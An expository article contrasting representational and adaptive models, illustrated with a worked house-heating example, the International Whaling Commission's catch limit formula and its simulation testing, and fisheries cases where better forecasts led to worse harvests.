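# Representational and Adaptive Models: Why a Model Tuned by Feedback May Neither Explain nor Transfer

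## What separates a representational model from an adaptive one

A model is a stand-in that keeps some features of its subject and leaves out the rest. It may be an equation, a computer program, a table of numbers or a description in words. Scientists build models to describe and explain. Governments, companies and engineers also use them to decide what to do, and a model can work well for that purpose without explaining much. An engineer may adjust a controller's settings until a machine runs smoothly without knowing why those settings work or whether they would work on another machine.

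In *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, Edmonds and Gershenson (2013) traced many of the troubles with computer models built for governments to the assumption that a model will be useful for a purpose, or in a setting, other than the one its builders tested it for. In the paper, which they published in 2015 as a chapter of the *Handbook on Complexity and Public Policy*, they distinguished two kinds of model, which they called representational and adaptive.

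In a representational model, the parts correspond to things that people have observed or measured, and people judge the model by how accurately it predicts those things. This correspondence means that users can learn about the system's structure by examining the model, and can use it to explore what-if questions. Such models take a long time to build. They usually rest on a theory of the system, and they often come from experts who don't work closely with the people making the decisions.

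An adaptive model is part of a process for choosing actions. It takes in observations of the world, including indicators of success, and its output helps determine an intervention, which is an action that sets some part of the system rather than observing it. A person or an automatic procedure then changes the model according to how well the action turned out, for instance by marking down the parts that led to a poor result. Feedback is information about the results of past actions that is used in this way to change the model or the next action. An adaptive model is good if the actions it helps choose work well. It "may not represent any aspect of the world at all", as Edmonds and Gershenson put it, and still be a useful link between observations and actions.

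Whether a model is representational or adaptive depends on how it is used, so the same equation could be either. A computer program's rules specify exactly what it does with its numbers but not what the numbers stand for, so mathematical precision doesn't determine which kind of model it is. Edmonds and Gershenson mention automated trading, in which people connect a program directly to a market. It is often unclear whether such a program represents anything observed, and they describe it as more of a participant in the market than a representation of it.

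### A house with two controllers

Take a house that loses 0.2 kilowatts (kW) of heat for every degree by which the inside is warmer than the outside. The owner wants 20 °C indoors. The temperature holds steady when the heater supplies exactly what the house loses, so a controller can compute the setting it needs:

heater setting in kW = 0.2 × (20 − outside temperature)

This gives 4 kW when it is 0 °C outside and 2 kW when it is 10 °C. The controller is representational because the 0.2 stands for heat loss through the walls and windows, which anyone can check by measuring them.

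The adaptive controller stores no figure for heat loss through the walls. It keeps a table with one heater setting for each whole degree outside, from 0 to 10 °C. Each night it looks up the setting, runs the heater until the indoor temperature settles, reads the indoor thermometer, and corrects that one entry by 0.1 kW for every degree of error. If the entry for 0 °C starts at 2 kW, the house settles at 10 °C, ten degrees short of the target, so the controller raises the entry to 3 kW. On the next 0 °C night the house settles at 15 °C, and the controller raises the entry to 3.5 kW. Each correction halves the error, so the entry approaches 4 kW.

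Both controllers are decision rules, meaning they turn observations into actions. Once the table has had enough nights to settle, they take the same action anywhere between 0 and 10 °C. Nobody in the living room could tell which one was running, but someone who inspected the controllers could. The owner can use the formula to work out that a target of 22 °C would take 4.4 kW on a freezing night, or how much less heat a better-insulated house would need. The table only lists the heat to supply at each outdoor temperature, such as 4 kW at 0 °C, so the owner can't work out either of these from it.

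### What enough feedback will do

Edmonds and Gershenson claim, without proof, that if a model has enough adjustable parameters that it could indicate the correct action from its available inputs, then with enough training it eventually will. The inputs must therefore be enough to determine the correct action. Suppose wind raises the heat loss to 0.25 kW per degree on some nights. A freezing night then needs 5 kW with wind and 4 kW without, but a table that takes in only the temperature has a single entry for both. More feedback will just push that entry up and down, so the table needs another column for wind.

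So much training fits the model to the situation in which it was trained. Tuning means adjusting a model's parameters until its output or performance meets a target in a given situation or data set. Edmonds and Gershenson expect a well-adapted model to be so finely tuned to one situation that it will probably be useless to people in similar ones. They also think it is unlikely to help much in exploring cases not yet observed, and that after some fundamental change it "may well give totally the wrong answers".

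A shift is a change from the conditions in which people tuned a model to those in which they use it. A model transfers if it still works in a situation other than the one that shaped it.

A cold snap shows the difference between the two controllers. At −10 °C the formula gives 6 kW and the house stays at 20 °C. The table has no entry for −10 °C, so it uses the nearest one, 4 kW for freezing nights. That keeps the house only 20 degrees warmer than the air outside, so the temperature indoors falls to 10 °C. The formula transfers because heat loss is still proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature when it is below zero outside. The builder had to assume this, but could write the assumption down for somebody else to check.

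Suppose the owner now insulates the house so that it loses half as much heat. On the next freezing night, the table's 4 kW drives the indoor temperature to 40 °C. The formula's 4 kW does the same, since nobody has updated the controller to account for the insulation. A representational model can therefore also fail when conditions change, but Edmonds and Gershenson claim that if the situation changes in a way the model explicitly encodes, one might be able to change its settings to suit. Here the owner can replace 0.2 with 0.1 before the first cold night, which corrects the output for every outside temperature at once. Correcting the table takes one overheated night for each of its eleven entries.

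The table at least recovers, which is a real advantage when nobody knows what has changed, but recovery depends on the size of its corrections. Suppose the owner had set the table to correct itself by 0.3 kW per degree of error instead of 0.1. This works in the old house, where the entries overshoot but the error still halves each time. In the insulated house, each kilowatt warms the rooms twice as much, so the same correction is too strong. The entry for 0 °C drops from 4 kW to zero and the house freezes. The entry then jumps to 6 kW, the house reaches 60 °C, and the swings never stop. The table never arrives at the correct 2 kW, even though it has the right inputs, as many parameters as before, and unlimited feedback. So the claim that enough training will do the job needs a further condition, that the procedure for adapting still works after the shift.

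### A weak heater

Adaptation does better when the problem is something the formula leaves out. Suppose the house again loses 0.2 kW per degree, but the heater delivers only 80% of its setting. On a freezing night the formula still gives a setting of 4 kW, so the heater delivers 3.2 kW and the house stays at 16 °C. The formula is right about the house, but this will happen every freezing night until somebody investigates. With the table, the first such night also ends at 16 °C, but the corrections raise the entry until it reaches 5 kW. The heater then delivers the 4 kW the house needs, without anyone having to find out what was wrong.

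Nobody can tell from the table which fault occurred, either. An entry of 5 kW could come from a weak heater in a sound house or from a sound heater in a house that had begun to leak 0.25 kW per degree. The other entries do not help, because both faults raise every entry by a quarter. This illustrates Edmonds and Gershenson's warning that inspecting an adapted model may not reveal why it works. Telling the two faults apart requires a different kind of observation, such as a meter reading from the heater.

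The ambiguity is harmless until something changes again. After a technician repairs the heater, it delivers the full 5 kW for the 5 kW entry, and the house heats to 25 °C. The formula was useless while the heater was weak, but it is right again from the first night after the repair.

The table does hold some knowledge, since the 5 is a fact about this house with this heater. Edmonds and Gershenson acknowledge that if adaptation is effective, the model may come to encode what works and what does not. Whether such success must at some point force a model to represent its surroundings is a separate and disputed question.

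### Models that are partly tuned

Few real models are purely one type or the other. The owner with the weak heater could keep the formula and raise the 0.2 until the rooms felt right, which happens at 0.25. The formula then gives the correct temperature on freezing nights and also at −10 °C. But the number that used to describe the walls now also compensates for the weak heater. Because it has the same place in the equation as before, a later owner might mistake it for a measurement of the walls and pay for insulation that the house does not need.

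Edmonds and Gershenson think that models in practice are mixtures of the two types. Adaptive models contain some theory, and representational ones go through rounds of adjustment. They advise knowing which aspects of a model are representational and which are tuned to the particular situation or data set. They do not explain how to find this out, which is harder than recognizing the need to.

Two of the models Edmonds and Gershenson review show why the advice matters outside heating. One is the simulation behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study for the Club of Rome that warned of a coming crisis of population, resources and pollution. By their account, *The Limits to Growth* used the simulation to illustrate an existing understanding but presented it as something more scientific. When Vermeulen and de Jongh examined the model in 1976, they found it so sensitive to some of its parameters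 that producing the published curves required tuning them. No decision process had adapted this model to its results, but tuning can occur in any model that has free parameters and a target.

The other is a simulation of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic by Bajardi and colleagues. It divided the world into regions joined by commercial flights, with simulated people who could be susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. By adjusting parameters, the modellers could reproduce the global spread of the disease. When they then cut air travel by 40% in the simulation, the epidemic peaked on almost the same day. Representational models are meant to answer what-if questions like this one, and a government could act on the answer that travel restrictions were ineffective. How reliable that answer is depends partly on what the adjusted parameters represent. They should still hold with fewer flights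 if they describe how influenza passes between people, but they might not if they also made up for some error in the travel network.

### The case for adapting when prediction fails

Gershenson (2011) argued in *Facing Complexity* that for many problems there is no alternative to adaptation. The usual scientific method isolates a problem, expresses it mathematically and solves it. This works for bridges and cars, which have few variables and fixed specifications. He argued that it fails when the problem changes faster than anyone can optimise a solution, and especially when the solution itself changes the problem. More knowledge does not always make prediction possible. Meteorologists understood the atmosphere well, but chaos still limited confident forecasts to a few days. Cars obey ordinary mechanics, but he estimated that a car's position in traffic could not be predicted much more than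 two minutes ahead.

Gershenson defined adaptation as a system's ability to change its behaviour in response to a disturbance, whereas prediction tries to act before the disturbance arrives. His main example is traffic lights, which are conventionally timed by predicting when an average flow of vehicles should reach each junction. In his design, each light favours the street with the higher demand. Cars on the quieter street wait a little longer and others join them, until the group is large enough to turn the next light green before it gets there. Cross traffic passes through the gaps between groups. The lights synchronize without communicating with one another. Gershenson reported waiting times more than 50% shorter. He also reported that a similar method for public transport, which responds locally to passenger demand and the intervals between vehicles, beat the theoretical optimum. Since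 nothing can beat a true optimum, this one must have come from a model that left something out.

These examples support a slightly different conclusion from the one the 2013 chapter needs. The traffic lights follow a fixed rule and respond to the cars in front of them, without storing a record of past successes. In the house example, they correspond to an ordinary thermostat, which switches the heater on below 20 °C and off above it, rather than to the formula or the table. If the heater has enough power, a thermostat copes with the cold snap, the insulation, the weak heater and the repair without a model of any of them. It can do this because it measures the result within minutes and a mistake puts the temperature off by only half a degree. Gershenson emphasized this timing, writing that his lights adapt at the same scale at which the problem changes. A government that changes a tax or a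 fishing quota may wait years for the result, and the damage may be irreversible by then, so it needs some way to predict the effects, even a poor one.

Gershenson called prediction useful and desirable, and asked people to complement it with adaptation and remember its limits. The 2013 chapter ends with similar advice to decision makers.

### What became of the two terms

The vocabulary does not seem to have caught on, even among people with the same worries. In *Computational Modelling of Public Policy*, Gilbert, Ahrweiler and colleagues (2018) drew lessons from models they had worked on, including models of influenza, household energy, livestock disease and water licences. They neither use the two terms nor cite the chapter, though they too urge great care in applying a model to something it was not designed for. In the insulated house example, the advantage of a representational model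 is that somebody can change the 0.2 after the shift. But only one of the models they describe still had anybody maintaining it, so in government there often appears to be nobody left to make such a change.

Edmonds later stopped using the terms but kept much of the idea. *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Inform Policy* (Edmonds and ní Aodha, 2019) was blunter about forecasting than the earlier chapter, stating that reliable prediction "has turned out to be infeasible for most social phenomena". It proposed running simulations to discover some of the ways a policy could go wrong, then setting up real-world measurements to give early warning of those outcomes so that officials could adjust the policy. A model with recognisable parts helps identify what to measure, and officials use the feedback to make corrections.

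Other papers use similar terms with different meanings. *Requirements and Assessment of Languages and Frameworks for Adaptation Models* (2018) concerns software that reconfigures itself while running. It separates "reflection models", which describe the running system and its environment, from "adaptation models", which guide the choice of changes. This resembles the distinction between describing and deciding, but an adaptation model in this sense need not change according to how well it has worked. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026), a classification of computer models that mirror particular real systems, calls a model adaptive if it improves its predictions through feedback. Edmonds and Gershenson would probably have called many of those models representational, because their distinction depends on whether people judge a model by its errors about the world or by the success of the actions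 it leads to. People can update a model every hour and still judge it only by its predictions.

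## The whale catch formula, a model built to decide rather than describe

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the body of governments that regulates whaling, voted to pause commercial whaling, partly because its members could not agree on catch limits. The existing method for setting them needed information about whale stocks that was too uncertain. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* recounts that the commission's Scientific Committee then spent more than eight years on a replacement, starting from the limits of its data. The resulting Revised Management Procedure is built around the Catch Limit Algorithm, a formula that uses past catches and survey counts to calculate how many whales hunters may take each year.

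The commission wanted stable catch limits, a low risk of depleting any stock, and the highest sustainable catch. Its goals did not include accuracy about whales. The formula contains a small model of a whale population, but its designers adjusted it according to the catches and stocks it led to. This makes it adaptive in Edmonds and Gershenson's sense, although, unusually, those results came from simulated whales.

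### From survey counts to a catch limit

The inner model is a standard fisheries equation, which gives next year's stock from this year's:

next year's stock = P − C + 1.4184 × μ × P × (1 − (P/K)²)

Here P is the number of whales this year, C is the catch, and K is the carrying capacity, the size of the stock before hunting began. The last term is natural growth, which falls to zero as the stock approaches K. The productivity, μ, is roughly the largest share of the stock that hunters could take every year without shrinking it. The equation leaves out age, sex and disease, and treats K as constant.

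The calculation starts with the stock at K in the first year of recorded catches. Given values for μ and for D, the fraction of K that remains today, the recorded catches determine the stock in every year in between. (Whale scientists call D the depletion, so a stock with a depletion of 0.9 is nearly untouched.) A third unknown is the survey bias, the ratio of the number of whales that surveys report to the actual number.

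The program tries many combinations of these three values. Each combination starts with a weight, called a prior, and gains or loses weight according to how well its history matches the surveys. The priors are uniform, so every value in a range starts with the same weight. Productivity runs from 0 to 5%, D from 0 to 1, and the bias from 0 to 1.67. A nearly extinct stock therefore starts with the same weight as an untouched one, even in waters where whalers have hardly hunted.

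Before comparing anything with the surveys, the program multiplies each survey's standard error, the usual measure of its imprecision, by four. A survey with an error of 30% is then treated as if its error were 120%. Sixteen equally good surveys together carry the weight that one would normally have, and at one survey every five years, the sixteenth comes 75 years after the first.

Each combination also implies a catch limit:

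catch limit = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P, or zero if D is 0.54 or less

Suppose 7,000 whales remain of an original 10,000, and productivity is 2%. The catch limit is 3 × 0.02 × 0.16 × 7,000, or about 67 whales. The inner equation gives natural growth of about 101, more than the catch, so the stock increases. Hunting stops if the stock is at or below the protection level of 5,400 whales.

The program now has a long list of possible limits, each with a weight. It sorts them from lowest to highest and adds up the weights until they reach a chosen fraction of the total, called the quantile. The IWC's version uses about 0.40. Imprecise surveys spread the possible limits further apart, and because 0.40 is below the middle of the list, this usually leads to a lower catch.

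### Settings chosen for their results

The inner model was meant to meet management objectives, "not to be a realistic representation of the population", according to McHugh (2011), in *Evaluation of the International Whaling Commission's Revised Management Procedure*. The priors likewise need not be anyone's best estimates. The constant 1.4184 would make μ exactly the largest sustainable share if the exponent in the equation were 2.39, but the exponent is 2, which makes that share about 0.95μ. This mismatch matters little unless someone treats μ as a measurement of the whale population.

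The fourfold error is the clearest case. A statistician who wanted the truth about a stock would give each survey its full weight, but when the IWC's scientists tried that, the catch limits varied too much from year to year. Like the smaller corrections in the heating table, the multiplier makes the response slower but steadier. McHugh tested this effect on a simulated fish stock. When she raised the multiplier from 2 to 5, the average catch barely changed and its year-to-year variation fell from 7% to 3.9%, but the response to real changes in the stock was slower.

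The protection level of 0.54 came from the commission's previous management rules. The commission decided to keep it, so the scientists tuned the formula by adjusting the quantile instead.

### Tuning on simulated whales

The scientists tuned this formula using operating models, which are simulations of the real system in which people can test a decision rule before applying it. They could not have tuned it on living whales, because a stock may take more than a century to settle under a new catch rule.

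*Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) tests the formula on simulated whale stocks. The operating model, which simulates the whales, is more detailed than the model inside the formula. It tracks whales by age and sex, and fertility falls as the stock grows. Each run begins with 30 years of past whaling. The computer then generates a survey with random errors and passes it to the formula, which uses only the surveys and the recorded catches. The formula sets a limit, the simulated whalers take that number, and the model advances the stock by one year. New surveys usually follow every five years.

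The modellers repeat the run with different survey errors and record how many whales are left at the end, how low the stock fell during the run, and how large and steady the catches were. To tune the formula, they adjust a setting until the median final stock in one scenario reaches a target. They then test the tuned formula in other scenarios, where whales may breed faster, surveys may overcount them by 50%, or whalers may have reported only half of their past catch.

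Fisheries scientists call this management strategy evaluation. Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, in *Management strategy evaluation*, say its defining feature is the feedback loop between the rule and the operating model. The method also lets scientists compare very different rules without agreeing on which one describes the stock best. The IWC compared five procedures for commercial whaling before it chose one.

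In *Strike Limit Algorithm optimisation*, Givens wrote that a procedure for the IWC's other task, regulating aboriginal hunts, could even be a "black box", because people would judge it mainly by its performance in simulation. The true stock is known in a simulation, so he could calculate the ideal limit for every year and fit a combination of several formulas' outputs to those limits. The combined formula usually allowed more hunting with less risk of depletion. But he used only two scenarios, one among the most optimistic and one among the most pessimistic, so his result is better evidence that the fitting method works than that the new formula would be safe elsewhere.

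### A hundred years was too short

The IWC's scientists originally ran their simulations for 100 years. This was a somewhat arbitrary choice, from a time when longer runs cost too much computing. Aldrin and colleagues extended the runs to 300 years and found that the traditional tuning had missed its target in the long run. Their results for the original tuning scenario, in which the least productive stock considered plausible starts almost untouched, were as follows:

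| Quantile | Median stock after 100 years | Median stock after 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4015 | 72% of K | 76% of K |
| 0.4629 | 66% of K | 74% of K |
| 0.5222 | 60% of K | 73% of K |

The simulated stock reached a low point a little before year 100 and then rose for another two centuries, so tuning the formula to 60% at year 100 meant tuning it to the stock's level near that low point.

The choice of quantile matters so little in the end because the surveys accumulate. Even with their errors quadrupled, they eventually narrow the possible catch limits almost to a single number, so the 40th and 52nd percentiles are nearly the same. After that, the original choice matters only through its effect on the early catches.

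The formula itself shows where the stock ends up. It stops changing when the catch equals natural growth, and setting the two expressions equal makes both μ and P cancel:

3 × (D − 0.54) = 1.4184 × (1 − D²)

The solution is D ≈ 0.75, close to what the more detailed operating model produced. This equation includes the catch rule's multiplier of 3 but not the quantile, so Aldrin and colleagues proposed setting the quantile at 0.5 and tuning the multiplier instead. Raising the multiplier to about 4.7 brought the long-run stock to 69% in their new tuning scenario, and the equation gives about 70%.

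They had another reason for fixing the quantile at 0.5. At higher quantiles, greater uncertainty can raise the catch limit, when caution would call for lowering it. Norway then managed its minke whaling with the formula at a quantile of 0.5222. The proposed replacement gave somewhat higher catches and in some trials left slightly fewer whales. Norway's fisheries ministry helped to pay for the study, but the point about the time horizon doesn't depend on the funding, because it also holds in the original scenario.

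### Die-offs and a growing capacity

The 33 trials include two changes that the inner equation cannot represent. In one group of trials, sudden die-offs halve the stock at random times, on average once every 50 years. In another, the carrying capacity doubles over the first century. Aldrin and colleagues ran the basic scenarios 400 times each and the others 100 times.

In later tests with 400 runs per trial and the multiplier at 4.7, no stock died out within 300 years. But at every tuning, the stock came close to extinction in a few of the runs with die-offs. The same happened at some tunings in a trial where the capacity doubled.

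The die-offs are a partly unfair test of the formula. By the inner equation, a sparse stock with a productivity of 1% needs about 50 years to double even if nobody hunts it. If it also loses half its members every 50 years, a run of bad luck could nearly wipe it out even without hunting. Comparing these runs with runs that had the same die-offs but no hunting would show how much of the danger comes from the formula. Some of it probably does, because the formula gives surveys so little weight that it is slow to reduce the catch after a real collapse.

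The near-extinctions in trials where the capacity doubled are more surprising, because a higher capacity would seem to help whales. The fixed K probably explains them. When a stock grows past its old capacity, the inner model can only represent it as almost untouched, and the catch rule allows the largest share to be taken from an almost untouched stock. In one of the 2006 trials with a doubled capacity, the proposed tuning reduced stocks in the unluckiest 5% of runs to about 70% of the original capacity, which was only 35% of the new one.

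### Two populations mistaken for one

A formula tuned on one set of simulated stocks may fail on another, and one way to find out is to simulate the other set and test the formula on it. In *Defining the appropriate 'Unit-To-Conserve' under the International Whaling Commission's Revised Management Procedure*, Martien, Gregovich and Punt simulated two neighbouring populations and had the formula manage them as one, a mistake that whale managers could easily make. The original trials had included a few such cases, with either no movement between the populations or 0.5% of the whales moving each year. Martien and colleagues tried a range of movement rates.

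Past whaling had reduced the coastal population to 30% of its capacity, while the offshore population was almost untouched. The formula set a single catch limit from the combined count. Whalers went offshore only when they could not take the whole catch near the coast. The test was whether the coastal population would recover to 54% of its capacity within 100 years.

When both populations had the same capacity and a productivity of 4%, it always recovered. At 1%, it recovered in 69% of the runs when whales moved between the populations at the highest rate tested, 0.5% a year, and in fewer than a tenth of the runs at lower rates.

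More precise surveys made the coastal population less likely to recover. In trials with a productivity of 4% and the highest rate of movement, it usually recovered when the survey error was 30%, a typical figure for large whales. With an error of 4%, it did not recover reliably at any relative size. The survey error is the formula's only measure of how uncertain the count is, so a large error lowers the catch and happens to protect a population that nobody knows about. A precise count removes that protection even if it covers the wrong group of whales.

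In the most extreme case, the coastal population made up a tenth of the total capacity and the survey error was 4%. The whalers wiped it out early in every run. The total catch was then more than double what it had been when the coastal population made up a fifth, because only one population was left, so the formula was managing the right unit. Judged by catch alone, this would have looked like a success. An error of 4% is unrealistic for most large whales, but the formula also failed to protect a coastal population of this size when the error was 17%, which good surveys can achieve.

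The Revised Management Procedure includes options for spreading the catch over smaller areas, and the IWC requires extra simulations for each stock before anyone uses the formula on it. These safeguards help only if someone thinks to simulate the right population structure. Martien and colleagues warned that even when 0.5% of whales move between populations each year, the genetic differences are too small for most existing methods to detect.

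### From whales to groundfish

McHugh tested a bigger transfer by applying the procedure to a simulated groundfish, a bottom-dwelling fish that lives up to 50 years and breeds slowly, but occasionally produces a very large number of young. She ran each combination of settings and conditions 500 times, simulating 135 years of management in each run.

She adjusted the settings one at a time and ended up changing only the protection level, from 0.54 to 0.2, a common threshold for overfishing. With that change, the average catch was 95 tonnes a year, against 96 for a comparison rule that used perfect information about the stock. The fishery never closed, and the stock was below 20% of its capacity in only one year out of 400. A simplified version of a rule that the United States uses on its west coast had a similar average catch but closed the fishery in 15% of years.

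The fourfold error, the quantile and the priors transferred to a different animal. This makes sense if they serve to handle the sparse, noisy data common to whales and groundfish. The protection level had to change because it reflected the IWC's goals for whales. A higher protection level would not have endangered the fish. At 0.4, the stock stood at 70% of capacity and the catch was 18% lower than at 0.2, so the whale setting of 0.54 would mainly have reduced the catch unnecessarily.

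The lower setting performed less well when McHugh started the stock at 20% of capacity. The procedure allowed fishing from the first year, and in the third and fourth decades the stock still averaged only 25% of capacity. Under the American rule it reached 33%, but that rule closed the fishery in more than 80% of years. Other conditions in McHugh's trials also favored the procedure. In most of her trials, the data began when the stock was near its capacity, and the simulated surveys measured the whole stock directly, which real fish surveys seldom do.

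### Testing the procedure, and who chooses the tests

*Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms* (Cooke, 1999) makes the general case for this approach. The risk of a single decision, such as this year's catch limit, depends on how people will set later limits. Taking 100 whales this year may be harmless if a poor survey would lower next year's limit, but ruinous if the limit will stay at 100 for fifty years regardless. Cooke concluded that scientists should assess the procedure that produces the decisions. Punt and colleagues add that the usual alternative, projecting a constant catch, overstates the risk because it ignores how managers would respond to new data.

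The argument is sound, but it moves the difficulty to choosing the operating models. Punt and colleagues accept this, saying that the value of an evaluation depends on how well it represents uncertainty, and that a poor one is likely to be less useful than a traditional best estimate followed by improvised advice. They recommend a range of scenarios wide enough that later discoveries should narrow it rather than widen it. They also want each procedure to have a schedule of reviews and a list of exceptional circumstances in which managers may override it.

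The Pacific sardine fishery shows why the reviews matter. Managers adopted a catch rule in 1998 based on such an evaluation, but later had to revise it because new data changed the estimated link between environmental conditions and the number of young fish.

### Where the formula is in use

The IWC adopted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial catch. Its members agreed that they needed an inspection scheme first, and their talks on one reached an impasse in 2006. The pause on commercial whaling is still in force. In 2026 Antigua and Barbuda and several other countries proposed a resolution that could have led to renewed commercial whaling, but it was dropped on the last day of the IWC's meeting (Kessler, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

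The testing method has spread much further. The IWC uses it for aboriginal hunts, and South Africa has used it for its main fisheries for decades. By 2014 the international commission for southern bluefin tuna had also used it to choose its management procedure.

Japan left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling in 2019, with catch limits calculated using Norway's version of the formula. In 2024, *A revision of the catch limits*, by Japan's RMP Team, used a tuning level of 0.6 and calculated annual limits of 56 sei whales and 154 Bryde's whales. If 0.6 is the traditional target for year 100, the quantile is again 0.5222, which is in the range where greater uncertainty can raise the catch limit.

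In the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Report of a Panel Appointed to Review Research and Recommendations* (2024), the reviewers accepted both limits as consistent with the IWC's procedure. They also noted that the limits assume the whales mix fully across areas that extend beyond Japan's waters, although the whalers take the entire catch inside those waters. Martien and colleagues saw the formula fail in a similar situation.

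Japan's team looked for a separate coastal stock of sei whales and concluded there was none. It found parents and offspring on both sides of the boundary of Japan's waters, and satellite tags showed whales travelling long distances. It also found a significant difference in one type of DNA between whales inside and outside those waters, which it attributed to family groups near the coast. The limit of 56 is less than 0.4% of the 15,455 sei whales in the area used for the calculation, so a hidden coastal stock would have to be small for the hunt to threaten it. But in simulations by Martien and colleagues, small coastal populations were most at risk.

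## Fisheries in which the better forecast gave the worse harvest

The whale formula sets catches using an inner model that its designers never meant to be realistic. Conversely, a manager can choose a model for its accurate forecasts, follow it faithfully, and end up with fewer fish and less money. Boettiger (2022) demonstrated this in *The Forecast Trap*, using simulated fisheries because nobody can run a real fishery twice under different managers and compare the results.

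### Bass, cormorants and herring

In the opening example, striped bass and cormorants both eat river herring. A manager must decide how hard to fish for bass and for herring, and then keep to that decision. Half of the manager's score depends on the cormorants, a conservation target, and the other half is split equally between the two harvests. The simulation has five species, including three competing kinds of herring, but the manager counts only the bass and the cormorants.

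Two simplified models treat the herring as one species and agree with the limited historical data. One model has the right food web. The other leaves out the feeding link between bass and herring and oversimplifies the one between cormorants and herring. Boettiger worked out the best fishing effort according to each model and then applied each result to the five-species simulation.

The model with the right food web accurately forecast bass and cormorant numbers well into the future. It correctly predicted that both would decline steadily under the fishing effort it recommended. The manager who used it got 38% of the best attainable score. The other model forecast too many bass and too few cormorants, and the actual numbers fell well outside its predicted range, but the manager who used it got almost the best attainable score.

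### Why a wrong growth rate can give the right catch

With five species it is hard to see why this happens, but a single stock is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the stock grows each year by

growth = r × stock × (1 − stock/K)

This is logistic growth, which resembles the growth term in the whale formula. K is again the carrying capacity, here 100 fish, and r sets how fast the stock grows. A small stock adds few fish because it has few parents, and growth is fastest at half of K, or 50 fish. If r is 0.4, a stock of 50 grows by 10 in a year.

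A manager who wants the largest catch in the long run should keep the stock where it grows fastest. That means catching every fish above 50, and none at all when the stock is below 50. Fisheries scientists call this rule constant escapement, because the same number of fish escape the nets each year. W. J. Reed proved in 1979 that it is optimal for this kind of problem if random variation is small. (A manager who values this year's fish slightly more than next year's should leave slightly fewer than 50.)

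Another manager has a model in which r is 0.2. This model forecasts growth of 5 instead of 10 at a stock of 50, but its growth also peaks at 50, so this manager leaves 50 fish too. Next year the manager expects 55 fish, counts 60, and catches 10, as someone with the correct model would. The catch depends on the count and on where the model's growth peaks, and changing the model's r affects neither.

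Any other single-stock model with its peak at 50 would lead to the same catches, however bad its forecasts. Boettiger wrote that such models "are not merely bad models getting lucky", because they correctly represent the one feature that matters for the decision.

### A closer fit with the peak in the wrong place

A model can also be close to the truth almost everywhere and wrong about the peak. That is what happens in the single-species simulation, for which an earlier draft, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), gives the equations. The true stock grows by 0.002 × stock⁴ × (1 − stock/10), in arbitrary units. The manager doesn't know this and has two logistic models to choose from. An optimistic model has r = 2 and K = 16, and a close-fitting model has r = 0.5 and K = 10. The equations give these values:

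| | Growth at a stock of 5 | Growth at a stock of 8 | Stock with the fastest growth | Stock without fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True stock | 0.63 | 1.64 | 8 | 10 |
| Optimistic model | 6.88 | 8.00 | 8 | 16 |
| Close-fitting model | 1.25 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |

The close-fitting model is much nearer the truth at both stock sizes, and it is exactly right about the size of the unfished stock. But a logistic curve always peaks at half of K, so with the correct K of 10 it peaks at 5. The optimistic model overestimates growth at a stock of 8 almost fivefold, and its peak is in the right place only because its K of 16 is wrong. Like the heat-loss figure that the owner raised to make up for a weak heater, the 16 doesn't describe what it is supposed to represent, which is the size of the unfished stock.

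A manager who always leaves 8 can catch about 1.64 a year. One who always leaves 5 catches about 0.63, less than two-fifths as much.

Overfitting does not explain this result. An overfitted model matches old data so closely that it predicts new data poorly, but Boettiger scored the forecasts only against observations not used to fit the models. Under his scoring rule, no forecast can do better on average than one based on the true process. Over 100 runs of 100 years each, the close-fitting model scored better both with and without fishing.

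### Learning that lowered the catch

A careful manager can keep checking the models through adaptive management, which gives each model a probability and revises it after each year's fish count. Despite its name, this approach treats the models as representational in Edmonds and Gershenson's sense, because it judges them by their forecast errors and ignores the size of the catch.

Boettiger started this manager with 99% of the belief on the optimistic model, which leads to the best catches. One round of updating moved nearly all of the belief to the close-fitting model. Later counts reinforced this shift, and the stock and the catches both stayed low. He then tried 42 logistic models covering a wide range of r and K. The results improved somewhat, but the manager still did worse than one who never updated the original belief.

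He reported these two results as −58% and −32%, which most likely means that learning reduced the manager's net present value by 58% with two models and by 32% with 42. Net present value is the sum of all future income, with later years counted slightly less. The wording is confusing because it gives the net present value itself as −58% of the value of using the optimistic model alone, which would make income negative. Income cannot fall below zero in the 2021 draft, which has a fixed price for fish and no extra cost for catching more of them. The preceding sentence also supports reading the percentages as losses, because it is about the value of information, meaning the result with learning minus the result without it.

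The steady catch of 0.63 is 62% lower than the steady catch of 1.64, which fits that reading. The draft reported a larger loss in the two-model case, where the learning manager got 31% of the value, so the exact size of the effect deserves little weight.

Under the draft's equations, growth doesn't quite match the forecasts at first, although Boettiger wrote that stock sizes and harvests would keep matching them, so the manager would see little sign of trouble. When the manager leaves a stock of 5, the close-fitting model forecasts growth of 1.25, but the stock grows by only half that. The obvious correction is to halve r to 0.25. This makes the forecast exact, but the model's growth still peaks at a stock of 5. The model is then right about the unfished stock and, on average, about each year's growth, but the manager who follows it still leaves too few fish.

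A manager can expose the problem by fishing less than any of the models recommends. If the stock rises to 8, the corrected model forecasts growth of 0.4, but the manager sees about 1.64. The difference shows that r was tuned to the growth of a stock of 5 and does not describe these fish in general, which more years of fishing down to 5 would never have revealed. The manager catches less while the stock recovers, and Boettiger cautioned that such experiments are not always a good idea. He also suggested considering a wider range of models and looking for decision rules that do acceptably well under many of them.

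### How far the result reaches

The paper does not show how common the trap is, and Boettiger said that no collection of examples could. He also chose the models. A carrying capacity (K) of 16 would be a strange guess for a stock that settles at 10 when unfished, and a flexible statistical curve would find the true peak with enough data.

He expects the trap to be more common in real ecosystems, where managers cannot observe everything and have few actions to choose from, because many different models then lead to the same decision. This makes it easier for a model that forecasts poorly to produce the best decision, but it should also make it easier for a model that forecasts well, so the argument does not show how often better forecasts lead to worse decisions.

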